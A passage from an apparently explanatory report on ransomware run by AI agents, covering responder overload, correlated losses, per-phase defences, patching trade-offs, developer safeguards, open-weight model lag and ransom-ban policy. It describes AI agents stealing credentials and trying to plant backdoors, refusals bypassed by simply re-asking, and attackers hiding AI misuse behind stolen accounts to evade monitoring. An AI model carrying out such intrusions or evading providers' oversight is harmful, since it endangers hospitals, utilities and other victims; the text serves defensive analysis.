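| Sophos | Incidents flat, but 23% more billable hours |
| Huntress | Flat |

Sygnia turned away as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June. Carmakal said response firms across the industry were refusing most of the organisations that approached them and prioritising customers with existing contracts. Small clinics and water companies are less likely to have such contracts.

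The survey is good evidence that many response firms were overloaded, but weaker evidence of how much harm increased. The figures cover all kinds of intrusion, not only ransomware, and these firms benefit when customers worry about being turned away. Requests for help may also exaggerate the rise, because a victim that one firm rejects will call another and be counted again. Rapid7's results resemble the second row of the worked example, with many more attacks but no more serious ones.

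A shortage of responders can still make each attack worse. Suppose a firm can handle 100 cases a month and normally gets 90. If demand rises by 41%, it gets 127 and has to turn away 27, about one in five. Those victims will take longer to remove the intruder and restore their systems. The increase in attacks therefore also raises the damage per success, an effect the simple formula leaves out.

### Many victims at once

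On the night of December 7, 2023, LockBit encrypted servers at Coaxis, a French company that runs computer systems for thousands of organisations, including many accountants. The attackers demanded $5 million. Univers Freebox reports that the attack disrupted nearly 350,000 businesses, that the first customers got their data back after a week, and that rebuilding everything took about a month. In a count of incidents, this would probably appear as one attack, just as ransomware at a single shop would.

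Losses are correlated when one cause harms many victims together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of losing their systems in a given year. If they fail independently, about ten will fail in a typical year, and neighbouring hospitals can take their ambulances. If all 1,000 depend on one supplier with a 1% chance of failure, the average is still ten a year. But in 99 years out of 100 no hospital fails, and in the other year they all fail and none can take another's ambulances.

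Insurers worry about attacks that hit many businesses at once because they would have to pay all the claims together. In 2019, Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published a scenario in which ransomware spreads by email and encrypts nearly 30 million devices at more than 600,000 businesses within a day. They estimated that this would cost the world economy $85 billion to $193 billion. The scenario is hypothetical and predates today's AI agents, but NotPetya had already caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

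Past averages are a poor guide to losses from rare, very large attacks. If an attack costing $200 billion had a 1% chance of happening each year, it would add $2 billion to the average annual loss. But ten years of records would have about a 90% chance of including no such attack, so someone relying on them would probably put the added risk at zero. If AI raised the yearly chance from 1% to 2%, the records would probably look the same for years.

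Even for ordinary ransoms, a few large cases can distort the average. Among Coveware's clients, the average payment in the second quarter of 2026 was about $1.9 million, while the median was $150,000, because a few large law firms had paid very large ransoms to a group called Silent Ransom. In the third quarter, the average fell by 45% even though the typical payment grew, with the median rising by 167%.

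Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles rare catastrophes badly because experts find it hard to judge how likely they are. They suggest modelling these events separately and telling decision-makers the probability that harm will exceed a given amount. For example, a health ministry could ask for the chance that 50 hospitals lose their systems in the same week. Unlike the average number of attacks a year, that figure would help it decide how many spare beds and paper records to keep ready.

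## What can defenders, AI developers and governments do?

Spare beds and paper records limit the harm after an attack has succeeded. An operator can also stop a campaign in almost any earlier phase, mostly with measures that predate AI agents. AI agents mainly reduce the time operators have to react.

Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, investigated a ransomware attack in which a person set the goals and AI agents did the work inside the network. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* reports that the intrusion took less than ten hours and estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks. The comparison is rough, because Unit 42 sells protection against such attacks and learned about the AI partly from the attacker during the ransom negotiation. But an intrusion that short can start on a Friday evening and finish before staff return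 to work, whereas a two-week intrusion would give them ten working days to notice it.

### Measures for each phase

| Phase | Measure | Does it work against a fast, noisy agent? |
|---|---|---|
| First access | List everything the internet can reach, remove what nobody needs and patch the rest | Yes for known flaws, less so for zero-days |
| Credential theft | Multi-factor authentication, few rights per account, no passwords left in files | Yes |
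| Lateral movement | Separate networks, above all for operational technology (OT) | Yes, if few connections remain |
| Any phase inside the network | Alerts and containment | Only if the response is automatic or someone is awake |
| Data theft | Keep less data and encrypt the most sensitive | Yes, unless the intruder also gets the key |
| Encryption | Offline backups that staff have practised restoring | Yes |
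| Disruption of OT | Manual operation | Yes, while enough staff know how |

Most of these measures work against fast automated attacks because they don't depend on anyone reacting quickly. With multi-factor authentication, for example, an agent that has only the password can't log in, however many times a minute it tries.

In its advice on ARTEX, the FBI told organisations to list all their internet-facing applications, including minor ones, and to look for exposed passwords and keys, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Minor systems matter because ARTEX is especially good at exploiting the ones that owners overlook, such as supplier portals and old services. An agent can test even the hundredth forgotten web page with little effort, while a person might not bother.

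An AI agent can't get past a rule that blocks unauthorised file changes by working faster. In the Unit 42 case, agents found passwords in the company's code and used them to take administrator credentials. They then tried to plant hidden ways back in by changing the files that set up the company's cloud systems, but such a rule stopped them.

Backups have to be offline because intruders look for them. The 3AM attacker's first recorded action was to take passwords from the schools' backup system. Guidance published by the NCSC on October 1, 2026, also covers the period before everything is restored. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) summarises the guidance's stages as an immediate response, a return to the minimum needed to operate, and a longer rebuild. In the second stage, a water company might run its pumps by hand while its billing system stays down.

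### Making use of the noise

Suppose again that an attack has 32 steps and that each attempt at a step has a probability *p* of 90% of succeeding. The agent can retry without limit, but each failure has a probability *d* of getting it cut off from the network. The agent therefore completes a step with probability *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

| Chance that a failure gets the agent cut off | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
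|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 5% |

A defender who catches half of the failures would therefore stop more than four attacks in five. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent never gets permanently stuck, so the first row is too high for a real agent. Defenders would stop fewer attacks if agents learned to fail less often or in ways that are harder to detect.

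Defenders have to cut off attackers quickly. In the PaperCut attacks, the agents that took over a whole network did so in 5 to 144 minutes, so an alert that someone reads the next morning is almost useless. Chester Wisniewski of Sophos told TechTarget that round-the-clock monitoring isn't enough without the ability to react at any hour. A small clinic would probably need software or a hired service for that.

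Containment also has to be complete. The agents in the Unit 42 case had set up several ways to get back in, so closing one would have left the others open. Unit 42 recommends software that cancels passwords, ends login sessions and isolates cloud accounts at the same time.

Automatic containment will sometimes cut off legitimate users. A false alarm on an office laptop wastes an hour of someone's time, but one on a pump controller could stop the water supply. An attacker might also trigger containment deliberately. A sensible compromise is to let software disconnect office machines and leave decisions about OT to a person. This works only if the plant can run without the office network, something Colonial Pipeline was not prepared to do.

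### Faster fixes and the November outages

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and they are finding many. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports that Microsoft's November 2026 security release fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier. People still have to assess, test and install the fixes, and most technology teams haven't grown to match the workload.

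Most of the flaws will never matter to any particular owner. The security firm VulnCheck counted about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026 and knew of attacks on 1,363 of them, or 1.4%, according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026). That is about six times the share that Google's team found for January to August, so the two probably define exploitation differently. Nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will use, so owners have to patch in order of risk, starting with systems that outsiders can reach.

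Installing a fix without testing it is worthwhile if testing would add more expected loss from a break-in than skipping the test would add from a system failure. Expected loss is the chance of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose a week of testing adds a 1% chance of a £5 million break-in, an expected loss of £50,000, and skipping the test adds a 5% chance of an outage. If the outage would cost £200,000, the expected loss from skipping the test is only £10,000, so the owner should patch at once. If it would cut off a town's water and cost £2 million, the expected loss is £100,000, so the owner should test first.

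In November 2026, American officials suggested that hurried fixes had caused a series of large outages. The evidence supports this for only one of the three best-known cases.

| Outage | The organisation's account | Was a security fix to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email and Teams, November 13 | A software defect, a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity | Not established |
| Air traffic control, November 13 | A router installed during cable work flooded the network | Apparently not |
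| Classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA), November 17 | A problem during "scheduled routine maintenance" | Probably |

The NSA didn't mention a security fix in its statement, which appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026). But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that systems had failed to restart properly after updates for the PHP flaws, including at the NSA. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* gave the same explanation, citing several other sources. The two accounts are compatible, since installing a patch is a form of maintenance.

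CBS News described the air traffic failure as a hardware problem. Clayton told Congress that nothing so far indicated that the outages were related, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Hurried patching is a risk, but these outages are weak evidence of how often it causes serious harm.

### What developers can do

AI companies can train their models to refuse harmful requests, watch accounts for misuse, give vetted defenders more access than the public, and hold back the strongest cyber features altogether.

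Refusals seem to influence which models criminals choose. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the FBI said DeepSeek's Flash models were popular among ARTEX users partly because they lacked safeguards. But the other reasons were price and ability, so refusals by other companies' models may have made little difference. The attackers who switched models also kept attacking.

Anthropic found and ended both the 2025 extortion campaign and GTG-1002 by monitoring how people used Claude. But by the time it reported the extortion campaign, the criminal had targeted at least 17 organisations. Attackers can also avoid detection by using someone else's account. In the Unit 42 case, they used stolen keys to run the victim's AI services, so their requests blended in with normal traffic and the victim was billed for them. Companies can make this harder by limiting each account's usage and checking any sudden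 increase.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give selected defenders access to capabilities that the public doesn't get, so that they can find and fix flaws before criminals have an equally good model. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview only to critical industry partners, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*. There is no public evidence that either programme has changed what attackers do, and any benefit would be hard to see because it would consist of attacks that never happened. A small water company is unlikely to be chosen as a partner, but it would benefit if the makers of its software were chosen.

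Holding back features, as OpenAI did with the public version of GPT-6 Astra, keeps the strongest capabilities from ordinary criminals, but so far they have rarely needed them. The PaperCut and ARTEX attackers got into hundreds of organisations with cheaper models, often through known flaws, stolen credentials or weak logins. The restriction matters more for attacks that need new zero-days or have to get past good defences.

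### What does a delay of four to seven months buy?

The main objection to all these restrictions is that a criminal can use an open-weight model instead. Its developer can't monitor or withdraw copies that people run on their own computers, and anyone with the technical skill can train the model to stop refusing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of the UK AI Security Institute's tasks, the testers could usually get it to comply just by asking again a few times.

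In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In February, it had estimated that the best models' time horizon, the length of the tasks they can handle, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader can, and one seven months behind about 36%.

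If the lag held, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would appear between August and November. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was such a large jump. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, did better than earlier open-weight models but was far behind the leading American ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with the most recent models, so the gap is compatible with a lag of several months. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with attacks.

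A delay of a few months would help some defenders more than others. A large software maker with early access could search its most important products and release fixes, which many of its customers would install in time. But even a longer delay might have done little for the Exchange server owners who still hadn't installed Microsoft's 2023 patch after four months, and owners of rarely patched industrial controllers would gain even less.

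Delaying attackers' access to a model is useful mainly if defenders can use it in the meantime, because otherwise the attacks would only be postponed. With early access, defenders could keep a lead of several months with each new generation of models, as long as the models available to attackers continued to lag behind. This makes vetted access more valuable than refusals alone, and it is a reason to give that access to the companies that supply small utilities and clinics too.

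### Reporting and security duties

Governments have moved much more slowly than the models. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| US incident reporting for critical infrastructure (CIRCIA) | Congress passed the law in 2022, but the duties aren't in force |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Still in Parliament, due back in the House of Lords on December 7 |
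| EU security and reporting duties (NIS2) | In force at EU level, with an October 2024 deadline for national laws that many countries missed |
| UK limits on ransom payments | The government announced a ban on December 3, but it isn't yet law |

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) would require organisations to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House on October 1 and that it was still under review on November 11. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

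One security executive estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). The draft would exempt most small businesses, but it covers some types of organisation, including hospitals, regardless of size.

The British bill would require a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. It would also make data centres and companies that run other organisations' computers warn affected customers, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). These warnings would matter most when many essential services depend on one supplier, as with Change Healthcare.

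The EU's NIS2 directive already combines similar reporting deadlines with a duty to manage security risks, mostly for medium-sized and large organisations. It allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most important ones. Its effect depends on how national authorities enforce it. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports that a new EU action plan includes a promise to promote the directive's implementation, which suggests that this work isn't finished.

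Even a 24-hour reporting deadline wouldn't have saved most of PaperCut's victims, because the mass campaign began the morning after the first break-in. But reports could help later victims and provide information that leak sites can't. CISA's new voluntary form includes questions about attackers' techniques, using the categories in MITRE's ATT&CK. If governments also asked what evidence there was of AI use in each phase of an attack, they could start to measure how common agent-run attacks are.

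### Should victims be allowed to pay?

Britain plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. According to CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*, medium and large companies would have to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours and tell the authorities if they paid. The government confirmed a similar plan in July 2025 but left it out of its 2026 legislative programme, so the new announcement doesn't guarantee a law.

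Banning essential services from paying ransoms could reduce attacks by making these services less profitable targets. In the UK's public consultation, 72% of respondents supported a ban and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered, according to Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*. But criminals often find out what an organisation does only after breaking in. The ban would then have to be enough to make them leave without stealing or encrypting anything.

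AI agents could make it harder for a ban on ransom payments to deter attacks. If a victim pays $50,000 and an affiliate keeps 80%, the affiliate gets $40,000. If each successful intrusion costs a human crew $5,000 in labour, at least 12.5% of the victims it breaches would have to pay for the crew to break even. For an agent that costs $280 per success, as in the example above for an undefended network, only 0.7% would have to pay. A ban that cut the payment rate from 28% to 5% would therefore make the human crew's attacks unprofitable but not the agent's. These figures leave out other costs, but they suggest that a ban has to be almost complete to deter cheap attacks.

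Many organisations may pay ransoms despite a ban. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Confirms Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Sector and CNI* quotes a lawyer who said paying was already illegal in Italy and cited a survey in which 43% of organisations there admitted to having paid. Victims may also hide payments or describe the attack as something other than ransomware, which would undermine the reporting rules.

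Criminals may not know which private companies the ban covers, because the government plans to tell infrastructure operators individually and not publish a full list. The Ukrainian site Novosti Mira, relaying a BBC report, says the ban would also apply to extortion over stolen data. Security adviser Jen Ellis, quoted in the same article, thinks the ban would have to be much broader to stop criminals, since they can disrupt essential services by attacking private suppliers.

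A ban on ransom payments also removes an option in an emergency. A hospital that can't restore its records might treat patients sooner if it buys a decryption key, even one that works imperfectly. Computer Weekly's opinion article *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* argues that governments should concentrate on fixing the weaknesses that let attackers in. The two policies work better together, because a hospital with tested offline backups can restore its records without paying. If hospitals lack money for backups, a ban could endanger patients at the first ones attacked, even if it deters later attacks.

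### Criminal groups and frontier AI

Novosti Mira reports that Britain has sanctioned 63 cybercriminals since 2021. Sanctions can freeze criminals' assets and make it illegal for victims to pay them, but they are less effective against people who live in Russia and use new names. Arrests and seizures have disrupted individual groups, but new ones keep appearing. Seizing money or servers may do more than exposing a group's brand name, because criminals who use AI agents still need somewhere to receive payment.

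Frontier-AI laws regulate the companies that make the most capable models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers lists offensive cyber capability as one such risk. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and most ransomware attacks would fall far below that threshold.

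Britain may go further. An October 19, 2026, amendment to its cybersecurity bill would help the government investigate AI cyber incidents and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details would be set after consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Ministers have also considered powers to restrict access to dangerous systems. Such powers could work against a company that runs its own model, but ministers couldn't recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

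### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Defenders have some lasting advantages. A software maker can search its own source code for flaws before release and protect every customer with one fix. An attacker usually has to find a flaw that the maker missed, in a system that somebody else controls. If a program has a limited number of serious flaws, AI could eventually help its maker remove most of them. In a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official who now works for an investment firm, called AI a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers.

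Attackers have an advantage because one way in can be enough. They can also learn from each fix where the old version is weak, so finding flaws protects only the people who install the fixes. Michael Clark of Sysdig argues that agents let attackers try every old flaw at almost no cost, which leaves unpatched systems more exposed.

In the long run, AI will probably favour defence for software that updates itself, such as browsers, phone operating systems and large cloud services. It will probably favour attackers for longer where updating requires scarce staff or stopping machinery. Nobody has good evidence of how long the transition will take, and the balance could change if AI agents get much better at avoiding detection.

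Small utilities could become more exposed to attack even as software as a whole becomes safer. Suppose attackers begin exploiting each flaw four days after its patch is released. A large company that patches in three days is never exposed. A water company that takes 60 days is exposed for 56 days a year if its software has one such flaw a year, and for up to 336 days if AI raises the number to six. A later version with almost no flaws wouldn't help if the water company kept running the old one.

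The water company would also lose the protection of being too small to be worth a skilled intruder's time. As larger companies became harder to attack, criminals would have more reason to target small ones like it.

Public money could reduce the gap. LBC's *Schools, hospitals and councils banned from paying ransom to hackers* reports both the ransom ban and £90 million to help Britain's small and medium-sized businesses, but that is less than £20 for each of the country's more than five million such firms. The money would do more if it went to the few that run essential services. Some of the most useful work is also cheap, such as taking controllers off the public internet, replacing default passwords and making sure that staff can still run the pumps by hand.

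Small utilities could share a security provider that installs patches and watches for intruders at night. This would solve their staff shortage, but it would give one company access to hundreds of water systems. An attacker who got into that company could reach them all, so the provider would need much stronger security than any of its customers could afford alone.
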